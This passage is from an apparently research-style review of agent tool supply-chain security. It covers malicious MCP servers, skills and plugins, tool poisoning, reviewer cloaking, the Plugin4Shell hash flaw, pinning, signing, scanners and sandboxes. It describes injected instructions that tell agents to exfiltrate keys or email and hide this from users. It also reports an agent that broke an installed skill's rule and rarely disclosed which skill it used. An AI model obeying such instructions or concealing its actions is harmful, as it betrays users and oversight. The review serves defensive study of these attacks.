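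The researchers confirmed a few cases by hand. One public collection still contained copies of a skill that security companies had reported as malicious, and other skills in the collection could load them. Another skill still referred to an MCP server known to steal email.

### What people have installed

Counts of published tools give unused tools the same weight as popular ones, a problem that download figures partly correct. Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, collected 177,436 tools from public MCP servers and found download figures for the servers behind 42,498 of them. Software development accounted for 67% of the published tools but 90% of server downloads. Tools that change something, for example by editing a file or sending an email, rose from 27% of use in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. Download figures don't show whether an agent ever called a tool, and they leave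 out remote servers that people use without downloading anything. *Exposed by Design* (2026) cites a Censys count of more than 21,000 MCP servers publicly reachable over the internet by May 2026.

Configuration files reflect actual installations more closely, because they list the servers a project is set up to use. Tounoussi and colleagues found 9,200 server entries in public repositories, but could match only 5,975 to a server in their own collection of 78,302, one of the largest available. About a third of the entries remained unidentified. Some of these may be private servers, and the matching rules may have missed some public ones.

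The best evidence on skills comes from Yan, Xu and colleagues (2026). They worked out which skills Claude Code would load for someone working in each of 20,947 public repositories from July 2026. This produced 5,106 lists of installed skills, containing 63,104 distinct skills. *One Skill Too Many* estimates that 23.5% of installed skills sat beside another that did the same job. Some projects had copied whole collections of up to 1,382 skills, and their owners probably hadn't read them all. The lists leave out most of the skills and plugins that people install only for themselves, because these rarely appear in public repositories.

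These studies can't test the first half of the prediction about spread, that nearly all agents in regular use load outside tools, because each began with published tools or with projects that already used them. A rough calculation suggests that dependencies are common among agents that do load skills. If someone picked five skills at random from SkillsMP, the chance that at least one had a dependency would be 1 − 0.634^5, or about 90%. That is close to the share of websites with outside scripts, although people don't pick skills at random.

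The second half, that most of what the tools load in turn is undeclared, holds for skills. It would still fail if hosts commonly showed users the whole chain, which nobody seems to have measured across hosts. Experiments by Yan and colleagues suggest that users may not learn which skill the agent used. They ran three Claude models with an installed skill, then added a similar one. The share of runs that used the original skill fell by about 20 percentage points, with no drop in the share of tasks completed. In one run, the agent followed the similar skill and committed its work to the project's version history, which the original skill forbade. When a similar skill replaced the original, the agent's final reply named the skill it had used in only 0.9% of runs.

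## Malicious tools in agent marketplaces, September 2025 to November 2026

The first widely reported malicious MCP server appeared in September 2025, ten months after Anthropic published the protocol. Most reports of such cases come from companies that sell security products for agents. Their descriptions of the code are usually easy to check, but their estimates of the harm are not.

### postmark-mcp

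Postmark sends emails, such as receipts and password resets, for other companies' software. It offered an official MCP server on GitHub but had not published one on npm. On 15 September 2025, a developer with no connection to Postmark uploaded a functional copy to npm under the same name, postmark-mcp. Two days later, version 1.0.16 added one line of code that sent a hidden copy of every email to the developer's server.

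The security company Koi discovered the theft when its monitoring software flagged the new version's behaviour. The developer did not answer Koi's questions and deleted the package. The deletion prevented new installations, but copies already on users' computers could keep leaking email.

Koi presents the case as a respected developer betraying his users after releasing 15 clean versions, and warns that a tool can be legitimate "for months" before it becomes malicious. But Snyk, another security company, dates the first version to 15 September and the last to 17 September, so the clean period lasted about two days. Postmark says the package impersonated it, and the package's name probably attracted more users than its brief record did.

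The model could not have detected this theft, because it only asked the tool to send an email, and the server's code added the extra recipient after that request. Attackers have also done this through written instructions, which a model could at least refuse. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an email skill whose instructions made the agent copy messages to an outside address without telling the user.

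### Fake prerequisites on ClawHub

ClawHub, the marketplace for the agent OpenClaw, attracted criminals in its first weeks. OpenSourceMalware found 28 malicious skills published there between 27 and 29 January 2026, and another 386 between 31 January and 2 February. The criminals disguised the skills as cryptocurrency trading tools and persuaded users to run commands that installed password-stealing malware. Trend Micro analysed one variant, which stole passwords, browser data, cryptocurrency wallets and files from the victim's desktop.

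*MalSkillBench* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026) classified 703 malicious skills from ClawHub and found that 607 (86.3%) required a fake prerequisite. Such a skill offered something ordinary, such as help with Google's office software, but its instructions told the user or agent to first install another program, which was the malware. Two accounts had published 81% of the skills.

Only 12 of the 703 mainly tried to change how the agent behaved, for example by rewriting its goals. The others used methods familiar from malicious software packages, although some adapted them to agents. One skill added a hook that downloaded and ran the attacker's code at the start of every later session, even if the user never used the skill again.

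Some attackers imitated the marketplace. Snyk's *Inside the 'clawdhub' Malicious Campaign* describes a skill that posed as ClawHub's official tool for managing skills. ClawHub removed it on 3 February, but a variant with a slightly different name was still up, with nearly 100 installations, when Snyk published its report. In June, *Scope Squatting on ClawHub Exposes AI Supply Chain Risks* (Underhill, 2026) reported a related problem. A scope is the part of a tool's name that identifies its publisher, and squatting means registering a name that users will associate with somebody else.

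### A test skill with a changeable link

In June 2026, the security firm AIR tested how far a suspicious skill could spread. It wrote a skill for designing web pages with Stitch, a Google design tool, and submitted it to a GitHub collection of 156 skills. The collection had about 36,000 stars, users' public marks of approval. According to The Hacker News (2026), the maintainers accepted the skill within a few days, which made it look as popular as the collection. AIR also advertised it on Instagram to marketers and designers.

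The skill contained no malicious code. *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill* (Hoppe, 2026) examines the file, which was still in the collection in September. It instructed the agent to consult the Stitch documentation, treat it as authoritative, install anything missing and spare the user the technical details. An honest author might have written the same instructions, but the documentation link led to a domain owned by AIR, not Google.

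At first, the link led to the genuine documentation, and every scanner that AIR tried rated the skill safe. After people had installed it, AIR replaced the page with instructions for agents to download and run a script. The script sent the user's email address to AIR and did nothing else. AIR says it reached about 26,000 agents, including some on company accounts.

The demonstration was harmless, but the method is a serious problem for reviewers, who can approve every file in a skill and still not know what the agent will read when it follows a link. Pinning the skill's version wouldn't help, because AIR never changed the skill.

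### The Paperclip clones

In July 2026, a criminal campaign published skills under a familiar name and changed them later. Its targets included users of Paperclip, an AI tool whose developers publish skills for it. On 2 July, someone using the name Karli set up a GitHub organisation with a name very similar to Paperclip's and copied the entire Paperclip project. By 5 July, the copied skills were on skills.sh, a registry run by the cloud company Vercel, still identical to the originals.

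Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* reports that Karli added a malicious installation guide to the skills on 11 July. The main skill files still described legitimate work and referred the agent to the guide only when it needed to install or start Paperclip. Some skills contained no malicious command but sent the agent to another skill that led to the guide. An agent that followed the guide ran a program that searched more than 100 places for passwords and access keys.

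The skills ranked eighth on the registry's trending list that day. They were still trending on 1 August, when Zenity Labs found them while testing a large batch of skills. Vercel and GitHub removed them within 12 hours of its report. By then, skills.sh showed more than 1.7 million installs across the family. According to TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever*, the researchers also found dozens of other malicious or dangerous skills and hundreds of reserved but empty names.

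Karli also published two malicious packages on PyPI. Researchers reported one in under two hours and the other within an hour, while the skills stayed malicious for three weeks. Karli used much the same malware in both places, so the difference is probably due mainly to how closely people watch each registry. PyPI has had years to attract volunteers and companies that inspect new uploads.

### Deadbugz and the fake Claude Code extension

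On 10 August 2026, one GitHub account proposed changes to 23 unrelated software projects in 74 minutes. Most would have edited the project's settings to add an MCP server for formatting and summarising text. According to *Deadbugz* (Fogel, 2026), the server counted each client's tool calls and behaved normally for the first three. It then returned new tool descriptions and prompts containing instructions to look for login keys and hide the search from the user.

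A quick test would miss this form of tool poisoning, because a reviewer who tried each of the server's two tools once would have seen only harmless text. But the attacker had published the server's source code, including the part that counted the calls, so anyone who read it could have discovered the attack. None of the 23 projects had merged the changes when Fogel's company, Pillar Security, checked, and the company identified no victims in its report.

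The most recent case is a simpler imitation. In November, Arghire (2026) reported in *Malicious Claude Code Extension Served in Cursor Supply Chain Attack* that an attacker had published a malicious Claude Code extension in the marketplace of the code editor Cursor. The extension collected information about the user's computer and tried to open a tunnel that would let an outsider connect to it.

### Four routes and their web counterparts

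Several of these cases used more than one route. The Paperclip clones, for example, were impersonations that changed after they were listed. The table compares each route with its closest counterpart on the web.

| Route | Agent tools | Web counterpart | Main difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious from the start | Most of the ClawHub skills; Deadbugz, which delayed its attack | Malicious ads from new advertisers | Publishing a skill can be free, while an advertiser has to buy space |
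| Changed after approval | postmark-mcp, Paperclip clones | Polyfill.io after its sale | Polyfill.io already had hundreds of thousands of sites, while these tools were days old |
| Impersonation | postmark-mcp, the fake ClawHub tool, Paperclip clones, the fake Claude Code extension | The fake Vonage advertiser, misspelt script domains | People search marketplaces by name, so a false name can bring in users directly |
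| Remote content swapped | AIR's test skill | Ads whose server changed them after review | A browser runs the new script automatically, while an agent must decide to follow the new page |

Impersonation was a much smaller part of the web's history with third-party scripts, where an impostor usually had to rely on someone making a typing error. Package registries are a better precedent for impersonation in agent marketplaces.

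### What download counts show

The reported figures for these cases range from nearly 100 installations to 1.7 million, but they don't count the same thing.

npm counts a download each time its registry sends out a copy of a package. npm's *numeric precision matters* explains that this includes copies sent to automated build servers, mirrors and robots that download every package to analyse it. These systems also download new versions, so a developer can raise the count by publishing often. Tenable's *Download pumping* describes attackers who first release many harmless versions for this purpose. According to a security engineer quoted by ReversingLabs, more than 700 versions of one malicious package drew roughly 50,000 downloads in three days (about 70 per version) without any real users.

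This makes the estimates for postmark-mcp look too high. Koi started from 1,500 downloads a week, assumed that 20% were in active use, and estimated that 300 organisations were leaking between 3,000 and 15,000 emails a day. But The Hacker News (2025) reports only 1,643 downloads in total, or about 90 for each of the package's roughly 18 versions. If robots downloaded each version about as often as in Tenable's case, they account for most of the total. Automatic download counts vary between packages, so this doesn't prove that there were only a few victims, but the figure of 300 organisations is a guess based on little evidence.

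Zenity Labs warns that the figure of 1.7 million installs for the Paperclip clones does not count individual users, and that it adds up installs of several skills from one repository. Individual skills showed nearly 300,000 installs each. If people usually installed the skills together, there were closer to 300,000 installations, some of which may have been automated or repeated. An install also doesn't mean that the malware ran, since the agent had to open the installation guide first.

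AIR's count is better in one respect, because it includes only agents that ran the script and reported back. But nobody outside AIR has confirmed the figure of 26,000, and the firm was about to launch its own marketplace of managed skills.

Download counts can also be too low, because a company may download a tool once to an internal server and distribute it to hundreds of employees from there. The counts are most useful for showing that a tool reached anyone at all and for comparing tools in the same registry over the same period.

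### How common malicious skills are

Scanners flag many skills that merely look risky, so the best base rates come from studies where people checked the flagged skills by hand. Liu and colleagues used the strictest process. In January 2026, they collected 98,380 skills from two registries and searched them for suspicious patterns, which left 4,287. They ran each one in an isolated environment with fake passwords to see whether it would steal them. Two researchers then independently reviewed the 762 skills that did something suspicious and confirmed 157 as malicious.

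*Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (Etteib, Lunghi and Bissyandé, 2026) used a small language model to select the passages most likely to influence an agent and a larger model to judge them, then reviewed 359 flagged skills by hand. *MalSkills* (2026) applied another automated detector to seven registries and reviewed by hand the 620 skills it flagged.

| Study | Skills scanned | Confirmed malicious | Share |
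|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 98,380 | 157 | 0.16% |
| Etteib and colleagues | about 134,000 | 131 | 0.10% |
| *MalSkills* | about 150,000 | 400 | 0.27% |

The three results are close, considering how much the methods differ. All are minimums, because nobody reviewed the skills that the first scan passed. Liu and colleagues also examined a sample of 413 unconfirmed candidates. They judged 1.9% of these to be missed attacks, which would raise the overall rate to about 0.24%. Another 93.2% contained triggers that had not fired during the one-minute test. If all of those were malicious, the rate would be about 4%, but a trigger that never fired is weak evidence of bad intent.

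A few publishers strongly affect these rates. One of them, which used a single template to imitate 85 brands, accounted for 54.1% of the skills that Liu and colleagues confirmed as malicious. Rates on ClawHub were much higher in its early weeks. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, cites a Bitdefender estimate that about 17% of the early OpenClaw skills it analysed were malicious. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026) confirmed 76 malicious ClawHub skills by hand. These are apparently the same 76 that Guo, Jia and colleagues attribute to Snyk, out of 3,984 skills, which would make the rate 1.9%. This is also a minimum, because the researchers had not reviewed every skill they had flagged.

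At a base rate of 0.16%, someone who installs five skills at random has about a 0.8% chance of installing at least one malicious skill. The risk is probably higher for someone who searches for cryptocurrency tools and lower for someone who uses only skills written by colleagues.

### Few poisoned MCP servers

Scans of MCP servers have found much less tool poisoning than researchers' attention to it would suggest. In March 2026, northecho-dev's *The MCP Threat Model Has a Blind Spot. 1,139 Servers Prove It* reported that a scanner flagged seven of 1,139 servers for suspicious descriptions or inputs, and that a manual check confirmed none as an attack. Two of the seven were security tools that contained the suspicious phrases because they searched for them. Li and Gao's earlier study found 18 servers with suspicious tool metadata across four registries, but some of the servers' developers had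 apparently just mentioned other tools carelessly.

Finding no poisoned servers among 1,139 doesn't prove that they are rarer than malicious skills. If 0.16% of servers were poisoned, a random sample of that size would still contain none about 16% of the time. The 95% upper confidence limit on the rate is about 0.26%. The two rates also measure different things. Most malicious skills delivered malware through a fake prerequisite, while these scans searched for hidden instructions in tool descriptions and so would not have counted postmark-mcp as tool poisoning.

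*Exposed by Design* lists tool poisoning among its findings for 47 of 414 servers, or 11%. This figure is not directly comparable with the low confirmed rates, because the audit covered servers reachable over the internet and reported vulnerabilities rather than confirmed attacks. The confirmed rates are better evidence of what attackers had done, although a server like Deadbugz could pass a scan that never called its tools.

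### Trust and clean versions

The third prediction was that attackers would do most of their damage through tools that people already trusted. It concerns victims, and nobody has a reliable count of them. Counting malicious listings suggests the opposite of the prediction, because most of the skills confirmed as malicious on ClawHub were fakes from the beginning. The Paperclip clones have the largest install figure, and they were clean when skills.sh first listed them, so they support the prediction if it is read literally.

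The details fit the prediction less well. postmark-mcp was clean for about two days and the Paperclip skills for six. On the day Karli changed the skills, the trending list showed 46,600 installs across six of them, a small part of the eventual 1.7 million, so most installs probably came after the change. Unlike Funnull, which bought Polyfill.io, none of the attackers in these cases bought or broke into a tool that already had a large audience. They used well-known names to gain trust, which was faster and easier than building their own reputations.

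The fourth prediction, that attackers would show reviewers a clean version, has more support. AIR's link, the original Paperclip clones and the three harmless calls in Deadbugz all work like the cloaking of malicious ads. But AIR only ran a demonstration, and Deadbugz may have had no victims. Of the undocumented behaviours Liu and colleagues found in malicious skills, 18.4% were triggers that waited for some condition, which a short review could also miss.

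Most of the 703 ClawHub skills were less carefully disguised. Their instructions openly listed the fake prerequisites, although the malware was usually somewhere else. This sample comes close to counting against the prediction. One likely reason for the weak disguises is that early attackers had few reviewers to deceive. Liu and colleagues note that neither of the registries they studied vetted skills, whereas ad networks had been scanning ads for years when attackers learned to cloak them. Registries have since added checks, but *MalSkills* still found 262 previously unreported malicious skills in three registries with checks. If the checks improve, attackers will have more reason to hide what their tools do.

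## Pinning, signing and scanning agent tools, 2025 to 2026

Someone who installs a stranger's tool has to check whether it is harmful now and whether it changes later. Scanners search tools for signs of harm. Pins and signatures help users and hosts detect changes, but only in the parts of a tool that the user's computer can inspect.

### What a hash can fix

A hash can pin only what a host can download and compare with an approved copy. Agent tools have some parts like this and some that a hash can't cover:

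| What the agent relies on | Can a hash fix it? | What can still change |
|---|---|---|
| A skill's files | Yes | Web pages the skill links to and packages it installs |
| One version of a package | Yes | The packages it depends on |
| A tool description | Yes | The program behind the tool and the results it returns |
| A remote server's behaviour | No | Everything the server does with a request |
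| Text fetched while the agent works | Only if the agent uses a saved copy | The live text |

A shop's support agent might use a remote MCP server that tracks parcels. An employee reads the tool description, "Returns the delivery status for a tracking number", and approves it. The host stores a hash of the tool's name, description and list of inputs. Later, the operator replaces the program behind the tool. The new program still looks up parcels, but it also keeps every tracking number and adds an instruction to some results that the model should put the customer's home address in its next call.

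When the agent connects on Friday, the host downloads the description again and calculates its hash. The wording is identical, so the hashes match and the host allows the call. The host can't hash the new program, which runs on the operator's computer. It could hash the results, but correct results also change whenever a parcel moves, so there is no approved version to compare them with.

The same check would have caught the "fact of the day" tool, whose server replaced a harmless description with a poisoned one. Horizon Shield, a small public register, runs such a check every day on a handful of MCP servers. On 17 August 2026, it recorded a change to the definition of one tool on its operator's own server. The register doesn't classify such changes as faults, because MCP allows servers to change their tools in normal use. A host that asked for fresh approval after every change would interrupt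 users even for spelling corrections, and they might stop reading the requests.

### Plugin4Shell

A hash also protects users only if a program compares it with what arrived. In September 2026, the security firm AIR, which had earlier spread a test skill with a changeable link, announced that four major coding agents left out this comparison. AIR's *Plugin4Shell* lists them as Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, GitHub Copilot and Google's Gemini CLI.

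A plugin marketplace often lists only the address of a plugin's code repository. To stop the plugin from changing, the marketplace can pin it to a commit, a saved snapshot of the code. Git, the program that manages these repositories, identifies each commit by a 40-character hash. If the marketplace pins a reviewed commit, the agent should install exactly the code that was reviewed.

Repositories also contain branches, which are names that the owner can move from one commit to another. Constantin (2026) explains in *Plugin4Shell* that a branch's name can look exactly like a commit hash, and that Git chooses the branch if both exist. The owner of a plugin's repository could therefore make the pinned hash lead to code that nobody had reviewed. The agent would install that code but report that it had installed the pinned commit. Gemini CLI had a similar flaw involving a different branch name.

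With Subresource Integrity, a browser calculates the hash from the file it receives. The four agents used the hash only to request the code, like an address. According to Constantin, a one-line fix would make the agent check which commit it received and stop if it isn't the pinned one.

An attacker needed control of the plugin's repository, for example through a stolen account or a sale. AIR had previously reported that 925 skills already in use had been hijacked through their repositories, affecting 134,000 agents. AIR calls Plugin4Shell a "zero-click" flaw because an agent could install the replacement without any action by the user.

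AIR says the flaw left millions of agents vulnerable, but an attacker could probably have reached far fewer. Its account implies that GitHub rejects branch names that look like commit hashes. The attack on Claude Code, Codex and Copilot therefore needed a plugin hosted elsewhere, but marketplaces usually link to GitHub. Restricting a marketplace to GitHub would not have protected users of Gemini CLI. AIR also has its own marketplace, which gives it a reason to emphasise the danger of others.

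Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026) compared AIR's account of the fixes with the vendors' own pages on 27 September:

| Agent | Fix | What the vendor's pages said |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Version 2.1.179, released on 16 June | The release notes did not mention the flaw |
| Codex | Version 0.146.0 | The list of changes included "Verify Git plugin SHA checkouts" |
| GitHub Copilot | None reported | No change that added the missing check |
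| Gemini CLI | None planned | Google had moved consumer users to another product in June |

Anthropic had a good reason to keep quiet about the flaw in June, because a clear notice would have shown attackers how to target the other three agents. That reason became much weaker once AIR published the flaw. Digital Matters still found no security advisory from any of the four vendors, so a user who relied on release notes had no particular reason to update Claude Code. GitHub's reference page for Copilot's command-line tool described pinned plugins as immune to branch changes.

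### Dependencies beneath a pinned server

An agent can install the pinned version of a tool and still run new third-party code, because the tool's dependencies can change. Zorz (2026), in *Your pinned MCP server may not be as pinned as you think*, reports a test by the network security company Corelight. On one administrator's computer, the settings specified an exact release of an MCP server. Nobody changed those settings over five weeks, but the server ran with 15 different sets of dependencies. Of its 69 packages, 23 changed version, including the MCP development kit and a package that handled encryption.

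This happened because a package usually specifies a range of acceptable versions for each dependency. A simplified example looks like this:

```
parcel-server 1.4.0           pinned by the user
  needs web-client 2.0 or later
    on Monday:    installs web-client 2.3.1
    on Thursday:  installs web-client 2.3.2
```

The pin fixes only the server's own version. Whenever the launcher rebuilds the server's environment, it downloads the newest permitted version of web-client, a dependency, from the public registry. If an attacker has taken over web-client by then, the attacker's code runs inside a server whose version number hasn't changed.

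A lock file prevents this by listing the exact version of every package, including transitive dependencies. Stricter lock files also include a hash of each package. One community server that Corelight tested came with such a file, but the launcher ignored it and selected the dependencies itself, so the author's pinning did not protect the user.

Frequent rebuilding matters because a hijacked package may stay in a registry for only minutes or hours. The assistant started one server 162 times in a week. Most starts reused an earlier installation, but the assistant built a new one about every two days. The servers on that computer connected to 11 management systems, including the company's firewall, so a malicious dependency could have done serious damage. In June 2026, a worm (a program that spreads by itself) infected MCP-themed packages on PyPI and tried to steal the keys of AI coding assistants.

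Corelight then reviewed 35 MCP servers from two vendors' catalogues and its own lab. For 23 of them (66%), the recommended installation fetched dependencies from a public registry on every start, or on each new installation or build. The sample was small and not random, so this percentage may not apply to MCP servers in general. But because these were the recommended instructions, even careful users would have had this problem.

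Corelight tested complete pinning by installing five servers from lock files with hashes, switching off update checks and starting the servers directly. Over two weeks and 457 starts, the list of installed packages never changed. But when Corelight froze one of the servers, 40 of its packages were already older than the versions the launcher would have fetched, including some that mattered for security. Somebody has to keep reviewing and replacing pinned packages, just as site owners have to update local copies of JavaScript libraries.

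### Signatures and provenance

A hash identifies a file but doesn't reveal who made it. Package registries use signatures and provenance attestations for that. Nesbitt (2026) explains in *Signing and Attestations Across Package Registries* that a signature ties a file to a key belonging to the registry or the author. If the registry signs whatever people upload, its signature shows that nobody has altered the file since. The registry would sign a malicious release uploaded with a stolen password just as it would an honest one.

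A provenance attestation is a signed statement of where a file came from, such as the source repository and the automated process that built it. In December 2024, attackers published malicious releases of Ultralytics, a Python package for computer vision. They got the first releases through the project's own build process, so these had valid attestations. They uploaded later releases directly with a stolen access token, without attestations. Software that required attestations could have rejected the later releases but would have accepted the earlier ones.

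Neither method would have stopped postmark-mcp, because the developer who owned the package added the malicious line. A signature would have correctly shown that the new version came from the same developer as the old one.

Few MCP servers have attestations. Schipper's *MCP server security scores are review prompts, not verdicts* (2026) counted 74,101 servers in September 2026, of which only 5,143 were on npm or PyPI. Of those packaged servers, 2,122 (41%) had an attestation, which is less than 3% of all the servers counted. Most of the others were code repositories that users copy and run. A user can pin such a repository to a commit but has no signed build record to check.

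Even the 41% is probably due in large part to defaults. npm introduced provenance in 2023 as an opt-in feature. Since July 2025, it has created the attestation automatically for developers who use "trusted publishing", in which an automated build process logs in with short-lived credentials instead of a stored token. PyPI's standard publishing tool for GitHub does the same. Even when a server has an attestation, agents may not check it before running the server.

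### Signed manifests and the official registry

A manifest is the file that describes a plugin, and a signature on it can let an installer confirm who approved its contents. Microsoft has documented a marketplace design in which every plugin has a signature and a declared list of abilities. The installer checks the signature against a list of trusted keys before it writes anything to disk. Users can't forget this check, but somebody still has to decide which keys to trust. No published figures show how many people use the design.

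The main shared format for plugins has no such check. GitHub's *Agent Plugins 1.0 in VS Code, Copilot CLI, and the Copilot app* (2026) describes a standard that GitHub published in August 2026 with companies including Microsoft, OpenAI and Amazon's cloud division. The standard lets developers package skills and MCP servers once for several agents. Its specification permits ten fields at the top level of a manifest, none of them for a hash or signature, and agents must ignore any other field a developer adds there. An agent's maker can define its own signature field in a separate section, but other agents won't recognize it.

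Hou, Wang and Blount (2026) defend this omission in *Agent Plugins package your skills, tools, and more*. They work at Google, which helps to maintain the standard, and argue that a code editor and a managed company platform have different duties to their users, so each should set its own rules for installation and trust. This is a reasonable way to get competing companies to agree on a format, but it leaves each company to build its own checks, and in Plugin4Shell four of them made nearly the same mistake. API Evangelist notes that the project lists signature verification as an open question and that Anthropic was not on its steering committee at launch.

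The official MCP registry deals with a different problem, whether a publisher is entitled to use a name. Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry* describes it as a central store of information about public servers. A company that proves it controls a web domain can publish under a matching name. For a server on npm, Model Context Protocol's *Package Types* explains that the registry also looks inside the package for the server's registered name, so somebody who doesn't control the package can't claim it.

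These checks make it harder to publish under another company's exact name, but they don't prevent similar-looking names, as SafeDep's *The State of MCP Registries* points out. They also don't show that a server is harmless. The Model Context Protocol project says that hosting and running server code are outside the registry's scope. In Schipper's collection, 18,946 servers, about a quarter of the total, had a record from the official registry.

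### How accurate the scanners are

Scanners are meant to check whether the approved code was safe to begin with, which hashes and signatures can't show. In *Rethinking MCP Security*, Chen and colleagues tested existing scanners on MCPZoo, their own collection of MCP servers. They got more than 37,288 servers running, so they could examine how the servers behaved as well as read their code. The scanners reported 96.89% of the servers as risky. When the researchers checked a sample of the alerts by hand, fewer than half were correct, and different scanners gave inconsistent results.

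A scanner that flags nearly everything gives a user almost no help in choosing. If one server in 100 is malicious and the scanner catches every malicious one, the chance that a flagged server is malicious is:

P(malicious | flagged) = 1 × 0.01 / 0.9689 ≈ 1.03%

Before the scan, the chance was 1%, so the user has learned almost nothing from the warning, even though the calculation assumes a scanner that never misses an attack. A clean result would be more useful, but only about three servers in 100 get one, and those three may not do what the user needs.

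Schipper's own scanner puts 63% of servers in its lowest risk band. The two results differ so much partly because scanners use different criteria for what counts as a risk. Schipper criticises scanners for displaying "found nothing" and "never looked" in the same reassuring green. His scanner labels 1,944 servers "insufficient evidence" because it had not read their source code, though they would otherwise have received good grades. Even an accurate grade soon goes out of date, because the servers in his collection together released an average of 3,657 new versions a day.

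Scanners also miss attacks. Zhao and colleagues generated 120 malicious MCP servers, ten for each of their 12 categories, and in 2025 ran them through mcp-scan, a scanner from Invariant Labs. It detected four, all with poisoned tool descriptions. It wasn't designed to find many of the others, and current versions may do better. But poisoned descriptions were one of its main targets, and it apparently missed most of those too.

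Using several scanners doesn't solve the problem if they examine different things. Koc and colleagues compared three scanners on their collection of ClawHub skills. VirusTotal looks mainly for known malware in bundled files, a static scanner searches for suspicious patterns in code and text, and NVIDIA's SkillSpector examines what the instructions allow an agent to do. ClawHub's automated review classified 206 of the skills as malicious, and the table also shows how many of those each scanner had flagged.

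| Scanner | Share of all skills flagged | Share of "malicious" skills flagged |
|---|---|---|
| VirusTotal | 7.75% | 72.8% |
| Static scanner | 6.57% | 12.6% |
| SkillSpector | 48.71% | 6.8% |

Of the 35,600 skills flagged by at least one scanner, 81.9% were flagged by only one, and 468 were flagged by all three. If ClawHub had rejected every skill with any flag, it would have lost more than half of its skills and still accepted 50 of the 206. If it had rejected only the skills that all three scanners flagged, it would have caught at most 14 of the 206, because SkillSpector flagged no more than 14 of them.

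Skills that SkillSpector flagged were less likely than skills overall to be judged malicious. Only 0.04% of them received that verdict, compared with 0.31% of all skills and 2.9% of those that VirusTotal flagged. SkillSpector was designed to warn about broad powers rather than malware, so this isn't really a failure. It gave its maximum risk score of 100 to a skill that openly copies a user's meeting notes to local files, and the review judged that skill clean. The warning could help a user decide whether to grant such access, but it is a poor reason to call the skill malicious.

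These figures measure agreement, not accuracy. ClawHub's review took the scanners' results into account, and Koc and colleagues have not yet published human judgements to compare its verdicts with. Some of the 206 may be harmless, and some malicious skills may have passed as clean.

### What agents and marketplaces check by default

The prediction that adoption of opt-in integrity checks would stay partial has held so far. Fewer than 3% of the servers Schipper counted had an attestation, and most of the installation instructions Corelight reviewed left dependencies free to change. There is no sign of widespread voluntary pinning. But nearly all of this evidence concerns what publishers offer, and nobody seems to have counted how many users pin their tools or check signatures. Corelight's administrator had pinned the server, but the launcher's normal behaviour undid much of the benefit.

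A few checks now run automatically. Up-to-date versions of Claude Code and Codex confirm that a pinned plugin matches its commit, but this doesn't cover plugins that a marketplace hasn't pinned. ClawHub scans and reviews skills before listing them, but as of May 2026 it had only proposed signing them. The official MCP registry checks publishers' names.

GitHub also lets administrators at its business customers block particular plugins, restrict installation to approved marketplaces, and allow MCP servers by web address, command or name. These settings can keep out tools that nobody in the company has considered. They don't prevent an approved remote server from changing, so an entry for the parcel server's address would still match after its operator replaced the program.

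## Sandboxes, permissions and the model's own judgement, 2025 to 2026

Some malicious tools will get past pins, signatures and scanners. The harm they do then depends on what their code can access and what the model does with their text.

### What local tools can reach by default

A skill's script and a local MCP server may both come from strangers and run on the same computer, but coding agents often restrict only the script. In Claude Code, the model usually runs a script through a shell command, and Anthropic provides a sandbox for these commands. Claude Code starts local MCP servers separately, so they run outside the sandbox with the user's full access, as do hooks.

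Defaults vary between products:

| Product | Commands the agent runs | Local MCP servers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Sandbox off by default | Outside the sandbox |
| Codex | Sandbox on by default | OpenAI's guide doesn't specify |
| VS Code | Sandbox available for supported processes | Sandbox off by default |
| Docker's agent sandboxes | Inside the sandbox | Outside the agent's sandbox |

Codex has the strictest default for commands. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, commands can write only to the current workspace, and Codex asks the user before running one that needs the network. Claude Code limits writing in a similar way if the user turns on its sandbox, but the user needs another setting to stop commands from reading the rest of the home folder. If a command fails inside the sandbox, Claude Code may retry it outside, usually after the user or a reviewing model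 approves.

VS Code, Microsoft's code editor, can also confine local MCP servers, but users must turn this on for each server, and it works only on macOS and Linux, according to Microsoft's *MCP configuration reference*. The container company Docker puts the whole agent in a sandbox, but Docker's *MCP gateway* says that local servers run outside it on the user's computer, some in their own containers. Users might reasonably assume that the sandbox also contains the agent's tools.

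Approval prompts also limit what tools can do. By default, VS Code asks before it runs an MCP tool call. Microsoft's *Extending agents with MCP servers* suggests a sandbox as a way to avoid constant prompts. Codex always asks before calling a tool whose author has marked it as destructive. This rule protects users from accidents with tools by honest authors, but a malicious author can leave the mark out.

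### What isolation takes away

A container gives a program its own set of files, plus any folders the user chooses to share. A weather server in a container with no shared folders can't open the user's tax return. If the container can contact only one weather service, the server also can't send data to an address of its author's choice.

Limits on file access and network access depend on each other. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* points out that an agent with open network access could send out the user's login keys, while one with unrestricted file access could escape the sandbox and gain network access. Putting the whole Claude Code process in a container also confines its MCP servers and hooks, but Anthropic warns that any permitted network access can still leak data the agent can read.

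WebAssembly, a portable format for programs, offers tighter control. Its system interface, WASI, gives a program only the files and other resources that the host explicitly grants. *MCP-SandboxScan* (Tan, Hao and colleagues, 2026) used WebAssembly to test MCP tools. It gave the tools selected settings and access to one folder, and blocked or controlled network access by default.

The drawback is that somebody must compile the tool to WebAssembly or write an adapter for it. Of the 30 programs in the researchers' test set, 15 ran only as ordinary processes. They also used the ordinary version of most of the real servers they studied, and they recommend running it inside an operating-system sandbox.

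### Text that leaves the sandbox

A sandbox would not have prevented the redirected emails in Invariant Labs' tool-poisoning experiment, because a trusted tool sent them. Tool results carry the same risk as tool descriptions. A currency converter in a container that can contact only an exchange-rate service could still return an instruction to forward the latest invoice to a stranger through the agent's mail tool. Security researchers call an agent that obeys such an instruction a "confused deputy", a program that uses its legitimate authority on behalf of someone who lacks it.

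Results can also carry private data to the model. Tan and colleagues planted recognisable fake values in settings, files and tool inputs, then called tools on 33 real servers, 12 of which returned planted values in their results. Some cases were harmless, such as an error message that repeated the user's input, but a tool for inspecting one server's settings returned a planted value word for word. A real password in the same place would have entered the model's context, where instructions from any other tool could direct the model to send it somewhere.

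### How often models resisted malicious skills

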